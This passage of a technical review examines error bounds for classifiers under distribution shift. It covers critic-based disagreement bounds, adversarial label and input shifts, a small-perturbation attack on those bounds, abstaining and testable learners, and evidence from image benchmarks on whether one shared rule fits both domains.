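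A small example shows how the second assumption can fail. Let source inputs be uniform between 0 and 2 and target inputs uniform between 0 and 1, with the label 1 above 0.5 in both domains. Suppose ĥ has threshold 0.52, so it errs on 1 per cent of the source and 2 per cent of the target. The critic "always 1" disagrees with ĥ on 52 per cent of the target and 26 per cent of the source, which gives Rosenfeld and Garg's bound a value of 27 per cent. The overlap contains the entire target, so ODD is at most 0 and the new bound is 1 per cent. This is much closer to the true target error of 2 per cent, but it is too low to be a valid bound. The assumption doesn't account for target inputs being twice as dense as source inputs in the overlap, which makes each error of ĥ there count twice as much on the target.

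Densities are hard to estimate for photographs and other high-dimensional inputs, so Mishra and Liu instead train a classifier to tell source from target. They start the critic from the parameters of ĥ and train it as before, but multiply the disagreement loss on each target input by the estimated probability that the input comes from the target. These weights discount the overlap gradually. With two classes, samples of equal size and a domain classifier that gives exact probabilities, an unrestricted critic would disagree with ĥ wherever p_S/p_T is below about 0.62, whereas Δ is largest when the critic disagrees at every ratio below 1.

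In the example, the ratio is 0.5 and every target input gets the weight 2/3, so "always 1" remains the best threshold critic and the weighting has little effect. Mishra and Liu acknowledge that their bound is no tighter in theory for a given critic. Any improvement comes from training a critic with a smaller discrepancy, which is safe only if the true labels also give ĥ a correspondingly smaller discrepancy.

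## How can an adversary construct a shift that breaks the assumption?

An adversary can attack the guarantees of the previous sections by choosing the target labels after seeing the classifier, or by keeping the labelling function fixed and choosing which inputs the classifier receives. Choosing labels can raise the joint error λ directly, but choosing inputs raises it only if the rules in H fit the labels of the new inputs badly. This can happen when those rules take only a network's features of an image as input.

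### Labels chosen against the classifier

The worst labelling for a classifier ĥ with no source errors agrees with ĥ on the whole source and contradicts it on the whole target. Rosenfeld and Garg draw the boundary of such a labelling, which has to twist between the domains. For example, suppose the source consists of (0, 1) with label 1 and (0, 0) with label 0, the target consists of (1, 1) and (1, 0), and ĥ predicts 1 for the two upper points and 0 for the two lower ones. To make ĥ wrong on the whole target, the adversary has to label (1, 1) as 0 and (1, 0) as 1.

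No straight line produces these labels. A linear rule gives each point a score s and predicts 1 when the score is positive. The diagonals of the square have the same midpoint, so

s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

Both points on the left now have label 1, so their scores must add up to more than 0, but both points on the right have label 0, so their scores must add up to 0 or less. The best line gets three of the four points right, so λ is 1/2.

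Simpler labellings cause less target error. If the adversary reverses only (1, 0), so that both target points have label 1, a straight line fits all four points and λ is 0. The target error of ĥ is 1/2. The largest disagreement discrepancy Δ of any straight-line critic is also 1/2, so Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is valid for this labelling but too low by 1/2 for the complete reversal.

The same equation holds with any number of features if the shift moves both classes by the same amount in the same direction, as a camera that tints every picture might do. No linear rule can then match ĥ on the source and reverse both classes on the target. If the shift moves the classes differently, a linear reversal may exist. A reversal is easy to construct when ĥ gives the whole target one label. Suppose ĥ had separated (0, 0) from the other three points. A line that separates (0, 1) from the others could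 then agree with ĥ on the source and disagree with it on the whole target. A critic can find that line, so the bound would correctly rise to 1.

### Does nature choose labels this way?

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that such a shift does not occur in practice, because nobody chooses labels in response to the classifier and the worst-case true labels would give it 0 per cent accuracy.

The remark about accuracy supports less than it seems to, because the bound fails whenever the true error exceeds it. If the bound is 30 per cent, an adversary only needs labels that make ĥ wrong on 31 per cent of the target. The observed accuracy is then 69 per cent, which rules out a complete reversal, but the critic condition has still failed.

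A classifier can have zero accuracy on the target even when the condition holds. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, each input is two numbers, and a classifier that relies on the first is perfect on the source and always wrong on the target, even though nobody chose the labels to defeat it. The true rule uses the second number and is linear, so a linear critic given both numbers can match it, and the bound is correctly 1.

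The argument from timing is stronger. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that the classifier depends on the true labels it learned from, so it can pick up a pattern that reverses in the target. But without an adversary, there should rarely be a labelling that both defeats ĥ and makes it look worse than any critic in H can.

The timing argument weakens when people adapt to a deployed classifier. A fraudster can study which transactions a bank blocks, and a spammer can test messages against a filter. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of spammers who evaded detectors of explicit images by using conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle laid over the picture. The study concluded that the spammers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks rather than mathematical optimisation.

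Adversaries usually cannot choose the labels. Goldwasser and colleagues point out, for example, that whether an image is illegal under US law depends on the image itself. But a spammer who finds one message that gets through can send it a million times, and the filter's accuracy on that spammer's mail is then 0 per cent.

### Inputs chosen against the classifier

An adversary can defeat a classifier without breaking the low-joint-error assumption by sending only inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. In the number-line example, source inputs lie between -1 and 0 and have label 1 above -0.5. Suppose no training example fell between -0.5 and -0.48, and the developer's interval starts at -0.48. The classifier errs on 2 per cent of the source, but it is wrong every time if the adversary sends only inputs from that gap. The interval from -0.5 to 0 is still right on both domains, so λ is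 0, and the covariate shift assumption also holds.

A developer with a sample of the new inputs can detect the danger. The critic that starts at -1/2 disagrees with the classifier on the whole target and on 2 per cent of the source. Its Δ is 0.98, and adding the source error of 0.02 gives the correct bound of 1. The sample has to be recent, because a bound computed from last month's mail does not cover messages that spammers have written since.

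To make the bound itself fail, an adversary has to find inputs on which the classifier is wrong but the critic agrees with it. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on image classifiers.

### An attack on the error bound

Marchant and colleagues used nine image datasets with 17 source-target pairs. They trained the classifiers on source labels with standard training. The critics were linear rules on the classifiers' logits. The attack altered 0, 12.5, 25 or 50 per cent of the target images and could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, a change people would hardly notice.

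The attacker wants to minimise the bound minus the true target error. The source error and the sample term do not depend on the target images, and the attack treats the critic's source disagreement as fixed, which leaves

ε_T(ĥ, h') − ε_T(ĥ)

where h' is the critic. Neither rate changes smoothly with the pixels, so the attack replaces both with smooth losses. Each step changes the selected images so that the critic agrees more with the classifier and the classifier agrees less with the true labels. The algorithm then cuts back any change that exceeds the pixel limit and trains the critic for another five epochs on the altered images. It repeats this 20 times.

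This attacker is very powerful. They know the classifier's parameters and the true labels, and they alter both the images the developer uses to train and test the critic and the images used to measure the true error.

Marchant and colleagues list the true error and the bound for each pair. The table shows how many pairs had an error above the bound, for critics trained with their loss, −log(1 − q), and with Rosenfeld and Garg's. It also shows how far the error exceeded the bound on Entity13, a benchmark with 13 broad object categories in which the target contains different kinds of object from the source.

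| Target images attacked | Failures, Marchant's loss | Failures, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Excess on Entity13, Marchant's loss | Excess on Entity13, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 2.3 points | none |
| 12.5% | 1 | 1 | 7.3 points | 7.8 points |
| 25% | 2 | 6 | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| 50% | at least 4 | at least 9 | 22.7 points | 24.8 points |

With Marchant and colleagues' loss, the bound equals 1 for seven of the 17 pairs at every attack level, so it cannot fail there, and all the violations at 50 per cent come from the other ten. Their loss gives clearly fewer violations than Rosenfeld and Garg's at 25 and 50 per cent. Without an attack, however, it gives one violation and Rosenfeld and Garg's gives none, which contradicts Marchant and colleagues' claim that their loss gives the fewest at every level. The advantage at 25 and 50 per cent is a conservative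 estimate, because the attack targeted critics trained with their loss, and a direct attack on Rosenfeld and Garg's version might do more harm. Marchant and colleagues ran each attack only once and warn against comparing individual pairs.

The attack made the bound fail on a re-collected test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Altering half of the images raised the true error from 9.3 to 35.7 per cent, but the bound from Marchant and colleagues' loss fell from 28.7 to 28.5 per cent, so a developer would have had no warning.

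The effect of such an attack is limited by the share f of target images it alters. The true error rises by at most f. The largest Δ in H falls by at most f, because the best critic for the original images is still available and its disagreement on the target falls by at most f. If training finds the best critic each time, the margin between bound and error therefore shrinks by at most 2f. On the CIFAR-10 pair, with f = 50 per cent, the margin shrank by 26.6 points out of a possible 100.

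The failures also imply a minimum value for λ if training found the critic with the largest Δ. The previous section showed that the target error is at most ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, h*) + λ, where h* is the best shared rule. λ must therefore be at least the amount by which the target error exceeds the bound computed from that critic, apart from sampling error. For linear rules on the logits, this minimum was about 0.23 on Entity13 with half of the images attacked. If training missed a critic with a larger Δ, λ could be lower.

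### Why simple labels stop being simple in the features

A person still sees the same dog in a photograph after the attack, so the labelling function is no harder to describe than before. But a linear rule on a network's features takes only those features as input. If the attack moves the dog's features to where the source domain has cats, the rule has to separate the altered dogs from the ordinary cats around them, and there may be no linear boundary that does so.

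The effect on λ is easy to calculate for a perfect attack. Suppose there are two equally common classes, the target initially has the same distribution as the source, and some rule on the features labels both perfectly. The attacker then takes a share f of the target images, equally from both classes, and gives them features typical of the opposite class. A rule with source error e now errs on a share e of the untouched images and 1 − e of the altered ones, so its two errors add up to

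e + (1 − f)e + f(1 − e) = f + 2(1 − f)e

The minimum is at e = 0, so λ rises from 0 to f. A more flexible classifier would not lower λ, because images with identical features now have different labels.

The features also have the same distribution in both domains, so Δ is 0 for every critic. If a classifier has no source error, its bound is just the sample term, while its true target error is f. The harmful alignment map caused the same failure on the number line, though in that case a training method, rather than an attacker, merged the inputs.

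The real attack was less complete. If the classifier's error rate on the untouched half of the CIFAR-10 images stayed the same, it was wrong on about 62 per cent of the altered half. The same calculation gives 93 per cent on Entity13. A critic that used the pixels or a different network's features might still tell altered images from ordinary ones, but an attacker who knew about that critic could attack it too.

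### Learners that abstain

If the shared rule survives, a developer can obtain a guarantee even for arbitrary target inputs, provided that the learner may decline to predict. Goldwasser and colleagues study learners that return a rule h together with a region A of inputs they are willing to classify. They reject everything outside A. Define

R_S = probability that a source input falls outside A
E_T = probability that a target input falls inside A and h mislabels it

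The true labelling function f belongs to a known class H and applies to both domains, so λ is 0. A learner achieves the guarantee, which Goldwasser and colleagues call PQ learning, if for every source, every target and every f in H

R_S + E_T ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ

Rejections are limited on the source, even though the model will be used on the target, because no learner can guarantee that it will accept a fixed share of arbitrary target inputs. With intervals on the number line, for example, the learner cannot distinguish the all-1 and all-0 targets of the third section, so it has to reject nearly all of their inputs. The rejection rate on the target is at most R_S plus the total variation distance between the domains, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the domains do not overlap, that distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

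Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works much like the critic of the previous section:

1. Train h on the labelled source data, and start with A containing every input.
2. Search H for a rule c that agrees with h on the source sample but disagrees with it on a substantial share of the target inputs in A.
3. Remove from A every input on which c and h disagree, and repeat until no such c exists.

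The algorithm does not need to be given f. If h were still wrong on many accepted target inputs, the search would have continued, because f agrees with h on almost all of the source and would itself be such a rule c. In the example with the gap, the rule that starts at -1/2 disagrees with the classifier between -0.5 and -0.48. Rejectron rejects that strip, which contains 2 per cent of the source and the adversary's entire target, so it makes no mistakes.

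The guarantee needs more data than ordinary learning. Suppose each round must remove at least a share e of the target sample, so there are at most 1/e rounds. A rule that agrees with h on all n source examples can still differ from it on about V/n of the source distribution, where V is the VC dimension of H. All rounds together then reject about V/(ne) of the source, and setting this equal to the target error of e gives an ε of about √(V/n). For intervals, V is 2, so 20,000 examples give an ε of about 1 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with an error of about 0.01 per cent for learning without a shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable.

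Another version covers an adversary who sees the source data, h, f and the algorithm before choosing the target inputs. The learner still succeeds because it chooses A afterwards. Methods that fix their rejections before seeing the target lack this protection, since an adversary only has to find one accepted mistake and repeat it. However, the learner needs a batch of target inputs before it can choose A. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an image filter could classify pictures immediately and run the rejection step once a day.

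They tested the idea on handwritten letters. In one experiment they repeated the classifier's mistakes many times in the test set, and in another they trained only on lower-case letters and then added capitals to the test set. They used a variant that needs no labels. It searches for any two rules in H that agree on the source and disagree on the target, as the HΔH-divergence does, and may therefore reject inputs unnecessarily. The simplest version was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were repeated mistakes or capitals.

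The guarantee depends heavily on the shared rule being perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule errs on a share η of each domain, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η. When η is 1 per cent, λ is at most 2 per cent, but √η is 10 per cent. They also warn that rejections can mainly affect people missing from the training data, and that collecting more varied data is then better than abstaining.

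### Learners that test the target sample

The third section introduced testable learning with distribution shift, in which a learner may reject the target sample as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define it by two conditions on the learner and the rule h that it returns, each of which must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the target error of h is at most O(λ) + ε, meaning a constant times λ, plus ε.
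- Completeness: if target inputs have the same distribution as source inputs, the learner accepts.

Completeness is a weak requirement, because a learner can meet it and still reject every target that differs from the source. The results assume a convenient source distribution, such as a Gaussian, but make no assumptions about the target.

A learner that abstains on individual inputs can also be used to accept or reject a whole sample. It rejects the sample if it would abstain on more than a small share of the inputs, and otherwise predicts on all of them. If the two input distributions are the same, it rarely abstains, so it accepts the sample.

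The main attraction of the test is speed. All known algorithms for computing the classical divergence take exponential time even for linear classifiers, according to Klivans and colleagues. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, their learner takes time polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε. The proof also shows where λ comes from:

1. The learner finds a linear rule ĥ with a source error of at most O(λ) + ε. This is possible because the best shared rule h* has a source error of at most λ.
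2. By the triangle inequality, ĥ and h* disagree on at most O(λ) + ε of the source. For the source distributions considered, the angle between their boundaries is proportional to this disagreement.
3. The learner tests whether any rule within that angle of ĥ could disagree with it on an unexpectedly large share of the target sample. If so, it rejects.
4. If the sample passes, ĥ and h* disagree on at most O(λ) + ε of the target. Since h* errs on at most λ of the target, the error of ĥ is also O(λ) + ε.

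This argument follows the classical one but replaces the divergence term with a test. If a target distribution would amplify a small disagreement, the learner rejects, whereas the classical bound would become looser.

A more general method compares the averages of products of features in the two domains and rejects if they differ too much. It works for decision trees and regions bounded by several planes, among other classes, but it only guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε. If λ is 2 per cent, that limit is at least 64 per cent, which is worse than guessing between two equally common labels. For convex regions, any such learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples when the number of features d is large, even if λ is 0. With a thousand features, that would be about a trillion examples.

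Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid the dependence on λ, using two targets whose inputs have the same distribution as the source. One target keeps the source labels, so λ is 0, and the learner must accept and return an accurate rule. The other reverses every label, so λ is 1, because any rule's errors on the two domains add up to 1. The learner's data are identical in both cases, so it again accepts and returns the same kind of rule, which is now wrong on almost every target input. Its target error is about λ, so no learner can guarantee an error of at most cλ + ε with c well below 1.

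Klivans and colleagues call this case contrived, and on its own it excludes only guarantees that fail at λ = 1. It doesn't exclude an error bound of λ² + ε, for example. To extend the argument to other values of λ, let the target reverse the source labels only in a region that contains a share r of the inputs. Every rule's source and target errors in that region add up to at least r, and the source rule's total error is exactly r, so λ = r. The learner receives the same data as when r is 0, so it must accept and return a rule that differs from the source rule on at most ε of the inputs. That rule has a target error of at least λ − ε, for any λ.

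This version is far less contrived. If a company changes its definition of spam for 5 per cent of messages and the mail stays the same, the learner will accept, and its target error will be at least 5 per cent minus ε. The perfect image attack has the same effect on a learner that receives only a network's features. The features of the altered images match those of the source, so they pass any test, and λ equals the share of images the attacker altered.

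## How often do image benchmarks satisfy the assumption?

Every guarantee described so far needs some assumption about target labels, so its practical value depends on how often one simple rule fits both domains in real shifts. This is easiest to check on image benchmarks, because their builders have labelled every domain. Researchers can hide the target labels during training and then use them to test the assumption, which a developer would normally have to make without testing.

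### Which measurements bear on joint error

A fall in accuracy from source to target does not refute the low-joint-error assumption, as the first section explained. A small fall is better evidence in its favour. A network's last layer is a linear rule on the network's features, so the sum of its source and target errors is an upper limit on λ for linear rules on those features.

The more direct test is to train a new classifier on fixed features with labels from both domains, as Liu and colleagues did with DANN features. A rule's error on an even mixture of the two domains is half the sum of its separate errors, so λ is twice the lowest error that any rule in H achieves on the mixture. Researchers can therefore pool equal numbers of source and target examples, train on the pool, and double the error on fresh examples. The test examples must be fresh because a linear classifier on the 2,048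 features of ResNet-50 can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 training images. The result is again only an upper limit on λ.

A classifier trained only on target labels may fit the source badly, so low target error does not show that λ is small, as the fourth section noted. High target error is more informative, because if no linear rule does well on the target, none can do well on both domains.

Part of λ may have nothing to do with the shift. Suppose the best source rule errs on 20 per cent of the source and the best target rule errs on 25 per cent of the target. Then λ is at least 0.45, even if a single rule achieves both. Subtracting these two errors from λ leaves the extra error from using one rule instead of two. That extra error is 0 here if the best rules coincide, and 1/2 for thresholds on the number line. The classical bound includes all of λ, so it can be useless on a hard task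 even when the domains don't conflict.

### Refitting the last layer

Rosenfeld and Garg cite three studies as evidence that a linear rule on a network's features can come close to the true labelling function under a shift. All three train the features first and then fit the last layer separately, but they use different data for that second step.

The earliest study, *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019), concerns data in which some classes have far more examples than others. The network first learned its features from the data in their natural proportions. Retraining only the classifier, on a class-balanced sample, then improved recognition. This procedure uses no labels from a new domain. If we treat a domain with equally common classes as the target, the balanced sample imitates only that target, so the study does not measure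 joint error. The benefit of moving the decision boundaries also suggests that the classifier trained on the source was not the best one for the target.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Its main example is Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling waterbirds from landbirds, made by pasting pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so a network can do well in training by relying on the background.

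After even those exceptions were removed from the training data, the network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4 per cent. On the same task with plain grey backgrounds, its worst-class accuracy was about 94 per cent, almost as high as for a network trained on plain backgrounds. The features still contained the information needed to classify the birds, though anyone judging them by the first figure would have concluded otherwise.

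Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the last layer of a network trained on the standard data with one fitted to held-out images, using equal numbers from each combination. They did the same for CelebA, a collection of portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1 per cent of the images show blond men.

They fitted the new layer on balanced data alone, not on a pool that also contained data in the source proportions, but their results still limit λ. Their mean accuracy weights each combination by its share of the training data, so it measures accuracy on the source. Any target that mixes the same combinations in other proportions has an error no higher than the worst combination's. The source error plus the worst combination's error is therefore an upper limit on λ for every such target.

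| Dataset and last layer | Source error | Error on worst combination | Upper limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 1.9% | 25.1% | 0.27 |
| Waterbirds, refitted | 5.8% | 7.1% | 0.13 |
| CelebA, original | 4.7% | 53.1% | 0.58 |
| CelebA, refitted | 8.7% | 11.7% | 0.20 |

Refitting reduced source accuracy by about four points on each dataset but more than halved the limit. A layer fitted to both domains might lower it further.

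The features do not always suffice. In another test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its upper half and a car or truck in its lower half, and the label depended on the vehicle. When the digit also matched the label in every training image, the network relied entirely on the digit, and even a balanced refit could not reliably recover the vehicle. The refit succeeded when 1 per cent of the training images broke the pattern, or when the lower half showed something simpler, such as another digit.

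Two experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, come closer to a direct test. In the first, Kirichenko and colleagues used a version with nine broad classes and created a second domain by giving the objects random backgrounds. A last layer fitted only on the original photographs was 86 per cent accurate in the second domain. Refitting it on equal numbers of images from both domains raised accuracy on random backgrounds substantially but lowered accuracy on the originals slightly. The drop reflects a real conflict between the domains, because backgrounds help to identify objects in ordinary photographs.

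The second experiment shows how much the choice of fitting data can matter. The target was a version of ImageNet in which an algorithm had replaced the natural textures with those of paintings. The original network was 76.0 per cent accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. That accuracy fell to 65.1 per cent when the last layer was fitted on the altered images alone, but only to 74.5 per cent when it was fitted on both sets. Training a whole network on both sets gave 74.6 per cent. These figures cover only one of the two domains, so they do not give λ. However, λ can hardly be below 0.24, because even the original last layer misclassifies 24 per cent of the ordinary photographs.

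In the third study that Rosenfeld and Garg cite, *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski always fitted the last layer on both source and target domains. They used benchmarks that contain several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They tuned a ResNet-50 on all domains but one and froze its features. They then trained a linear classifier on labels from every domain, including the one left out, and tested it on other images from that domain. Kirichenko and colleagues describe this layer as trained on the target domain, but it had to fit the source domains as well.

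Its accuracy on the omitted domain was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than that of the best methods that do not use target labels. It usually came close to that of an entire network trained on all domains, but fell about 5 points short on a few domains. So on most of these benchmarks, features learned without the target were nearly as useful as features learned with it, even when one linear rule had to serve all domains.

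To check whether the linear rule fit well only because it had thousands of features, Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the test on features from a network that had been pretrained but not tuned on the source domains. The linear classifier did not do consistently well on these, so the number of features alone cannot explain the result.

The study still gives only part of λ, because its main comparison reports the classifier's error on the target but not on the source. The target error alone can be large. With ordinary training, a linear classifier on such features was right on only 17.9 per cent of infographics and 12.6 per cent of quick drawings in DomainNet, one of the benchmarks. Even if its accuracy rose by 15 points on each, its error on both would still be above two thirds. The domains may not conflict much there, but λ would be too large for a useful bound.

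There are also signs of some conflict between domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a method that rescales and rotates each domain's features separately before applying a shared linear classifier. On Office-Home, whose domains are art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, this raised accuracy by about three points over ordinary training in every domain and made the domains' best linear classifiers much more alike. One linear rule on the unadjusted features may be adequate for all domains without being the best rule for any of them.

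### Error bounds on eleven benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg tested their error bound on eleven benchmarks. The shifts include fog and frost added to small photographs, satellite images from later years, tumour images from other hospitals, and photographs given to a model trained on computer renderings. They trained the classifiers in five ways: ordinary training on source labels; FixMatch, which also trains on the model's own confident predictions for target images; BN-adapt, which adjusts a network's internal scaling to the target; and the adversarial methods DANN and CDAN.

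They compared the bound with four estimates based on a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its top prediction. The simplest takes the average confidence on the target as the expected accuracy. Another starts with the source error and adds the drop in average confidence from source to target. The third, thresholded confidence, chooses a threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy, then takes the share of target inputs below it as the predicted error. The fourth, optimal transport, measures how far the target predictions are from the source labels when the two are matched as closely as possible.

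The table covers the three non-adversarial training methods, with δ, the allowed failure probability, set to 0.01. A prediction "holds" if the true error is no higher than the predicted error.

| Method | Mean distance from true error | Predictions that hold | Average shortfall in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12.2% | 11.8 points |
| Drop in confidence | 10.5 points | 16.7% | 12.2 points |
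| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 8.4 points |
| Optimal transport | 6.9 points | 25.6% | 8.5 points |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 0.1 points |
| Critic on logits, no sample term | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 7.2 points |
| Critic on full features | 28.1 points | 100% | – |

The confidence-based estimates are closer to the true error on average, but at least 70 per cent of them are too low, whereas an unbiased method would give estimates that are too low about half of the time. They also become less reliable as the true error grows, which is when a warning would be most useful.

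A developer could make these estimates more cautious by adding a safety margin. Rosenfeld and Garg learned such a margin from all datasets but one, tested it on the remaining one, and concluded that the adjusted estimates were less accurate than their critic bound. Their figures support this only for the largest margins. With a margin intended to cover 95 per cent of cases, thresholded confidence was on average 15.0 points from the true error, the same as the critic bound on logits, and optimal transport was 14.0 points away. Both adjusted estimates held in 94.4 per cent of cases. The critic bound has a clearer advantage in how far it falls short when it fails. It failed once, by a tenth of a point, while the adjusted estimates fell short by 8.8 and 6.5 points on average when they failed.

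For DANN and CDAN, the critic bound on logits held in 75 per cent of cases and fell short by an average of 5.3 points in the rest. On full features it held every time. Adversarial training tends to remove the differences that a critic depends on, as the fifth section explained, but it seems to leave enough of them in the full features. The logit results also show why average accuracy is a poor guide to a bound's reliability. These bounds were on average only 9.4 points from the true error, closer than for the other training methods, because they were lower.

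The percentages for logits correspond to 89 of 90 cases and 45 of 60, which suggests 30 shifts, each tried with three non-adversarial and two adversarial methods. One failure in 90 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 per cent if the cases are all independent, or about 15 per cent if only the 30 shifts are.

High coverage does not show that λ is small. In the number-line example, the critic condition held for thresholds even though λ was 1/2. A bound can also hold because it is loose. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* lists true errors and bounds for individual shifts, including the following ones with unaltered images. These values come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

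| Target | True error | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, Marchant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected images | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 with altered contrast | 33.0% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Satellite images, 2016–18 | 47.1% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| Entity13, different kinds of object | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |

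A coverage figure gives equal weight to every bound that holds, even one that could not have failed. The clip art bound was of this kind, so its success is no evidence for the critic condition. The frost bound could have failed and was still informative. On Entity13, whether the bound held depended on the loss used to train the critic.

In some cases, the bound also held only because of the sample term. Without that term, the bound on logits held in only 75.6 per cent of the non-adversarial cases and fell short by an average of 7.2 points in the rest. Chance alone could produce shortfalls of that size in the smallest target sets, but not in a sample of several thousand. The averages combine small and large samples, so they do not show how often the condition itself failed.

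### What the certification test decided

Rosenfeld and Garg's certification test, introduced in the fifth section, uses target labels to check the critic condition for a particular classifier and shift. They applied it to the non-adversarial cases, after excluding the little over 20 per cent that had fewer than 500 target examples. The test certified the condition in 39 of the remaining 70 cases (55.7 per cent) with critics on full features, and in 18 (25.7 per cent) with critics on logits.

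They set the probability of a false certificate to one in a million for each case. Across 70 cases, the chance of even one false certificate is therefore below 1 in 14,000, so the condition is very well established for the certified cases.

The other cases are undecided because the test requires a large margin. It certifies the condition only when the measured target error is well below the sum of the source error and the critic's discrepancy Δ. With 10,000 source examples, the required margin is about 7 points for 10,000 target examples and about 24 points for 500. If the condition held by only 5 points, the test would probably miss it at either sample size.

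This also explains why full features did better than logits. Critics using full features achieve larger discrepancies, which leave more room between the bound and the true error. A bound that exactly matched the true error would be ideal for a developer, but no finite sample could certify it. Logits therefore have a lower certification rate partly because their bounds are tighter.

No measured error in the non-adversarial cases was high enough to refute the condition either, so it may narrowly hold or fail in each undecided case. A hundred times as many examples would make the margin ten times smaller and settle many of these cases.

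Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, besides individual refutations, a failure rate significantly above δ would show that the condition is sometimes false. They say that this never occurs in their experiments, which is true of the non-adversarial cases. For adversarial features, however, the bound on logits failed in 15 of 60 cases when the allowed rate was 1 per cent, so by their criterion the condition must be false for some of those classifiers.

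### The replication

Marchant and colleagues reran these experiments in 2025 with the original code, on 130 combinations of shift and trained model, and compared the share of failed bounds with the chosen δ. In the original experiments, this share had been at or below δ. In the rerun, it exceeded δ when δ was small, both with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and with Marchant and colleagues' own loss, although the latter gave a share closer to δ for most values of δ.

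The two comparisons may not cover the same models. Rosenfeld and Garg's check left out DANN and CDAN, while the replication used all five training methods. With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, 13 bounds failed for adversarially trained models. If the replication's failure rates include these models, those 13 failures alone make up 10 per cent of the 130 combinations. The excess at small δ is also sensitive to a few cases, since one failure in 130 is 0.8 per cent.

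Neither point removes the problem. Hoeffding's inequality, which supplies the sample term, usually overstates how far a sample estimate will be from the true value. If the critic condition always held, failures should therefore be rarer than δ, not more frequent. The replication is evidence that the condition fails for some trained models, but it does not show how common this is with ordinary training.

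It also shows that some failures came from training the critic badly. When Marchant and colleagues' loss was used to choose a critic from the same class, failures for adversarially trained models fell from 13 to 6, so at least seven of the original failures disappeared. In those cases, apart from sampling error, the class contained a critic good enough to make the bound valid, but training with the original loss had not found it.

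### How the choice of benchmarks favours a shared rule

These benchmarks nearly always use one definition of each label for all domains. A photograph of a truck keeps its label when an algorithm adds frost to it. In Waterbirds, the label depends on the type of bird, whatever the background. In Entity13 and its three companion datasets, the source and target contain different kinds of object, but one hierarchy assigns both to the same broad categories.

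This guarantees that the domains have the same labelling function, or almost the same one. That does not by itself make λ small, but it rules out the shifts that most obviously break the assumption, such as two hospitals using different criteria for the same diagnosis or a website changing its definition of prohibited content. Like the changed definition of spam in the previous section, such shifts can raise λ without any visible change in the inputs.

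The 98.9 per cent coverage therefore applies to these benchmarks and is not the chance that the bound will hold for a developer's next shift. The eleven datasets are also not very varied, since four come from ImageNet by the same procedure. However, researchers assembled the benchmarks for other purposes before anyone proposed the critic condition, so nobody chose them for satisfying it.

Another limitation is that most of the measurements above come from ResNets and DenseNets, and the replication used the same kinds of network. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Refitting its last layer on ordinary and altered-texture images improved its accuracy on corrupted photographs but not on a test set of artistic renditions. Much larger models trained on more varied images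 may have features on which a shared linear rule fits better. This would have to be measured directly, because higher accuracy on each domain separately would not show that one rule works for both.

### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, might suggest that the same rule works in both domains. Researchers can also use a related pattern in how often models agree with each other to estimate target accuracy without labels, but Rosenfeld and Garg's objection to trusting past experiments, described in the first section, applies here too.

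A line can appear even when λ is large. Suppose source and target have the same inputs, but the target reverses the labels of 30 per cent of them. If a model's source errors are equally common among the reversed and the unreversed inputs, a source error of e gives a target error of

0.7e + 0.3(1 − e) = 0.3 + 0.4e

Models with source accuracies of 80, 90 and 100 per cent then have target accuracies of 62, 66 and 70 per cent. The points lie exactly on a rising line, but λ is 0.3 and no choice of features can reduce it.

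The line can also be absent when λ is 0. On the number line, every interval that starts at -1/2 and ends between 0 and 2 has zero source error, but the target errors of these intervals range from 0 to 1/2, so their points form a vertical column.

In the Waterbirds experiment, refitting the last layer lowered source accuracy but raised accuracy on the worst combination. A developer who chose between the original and refitted layers by source accuracy would have kept the original, which has the larger joint error when the target consists of that combination.

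## Does the assumption hold for tabular records and inside language models?

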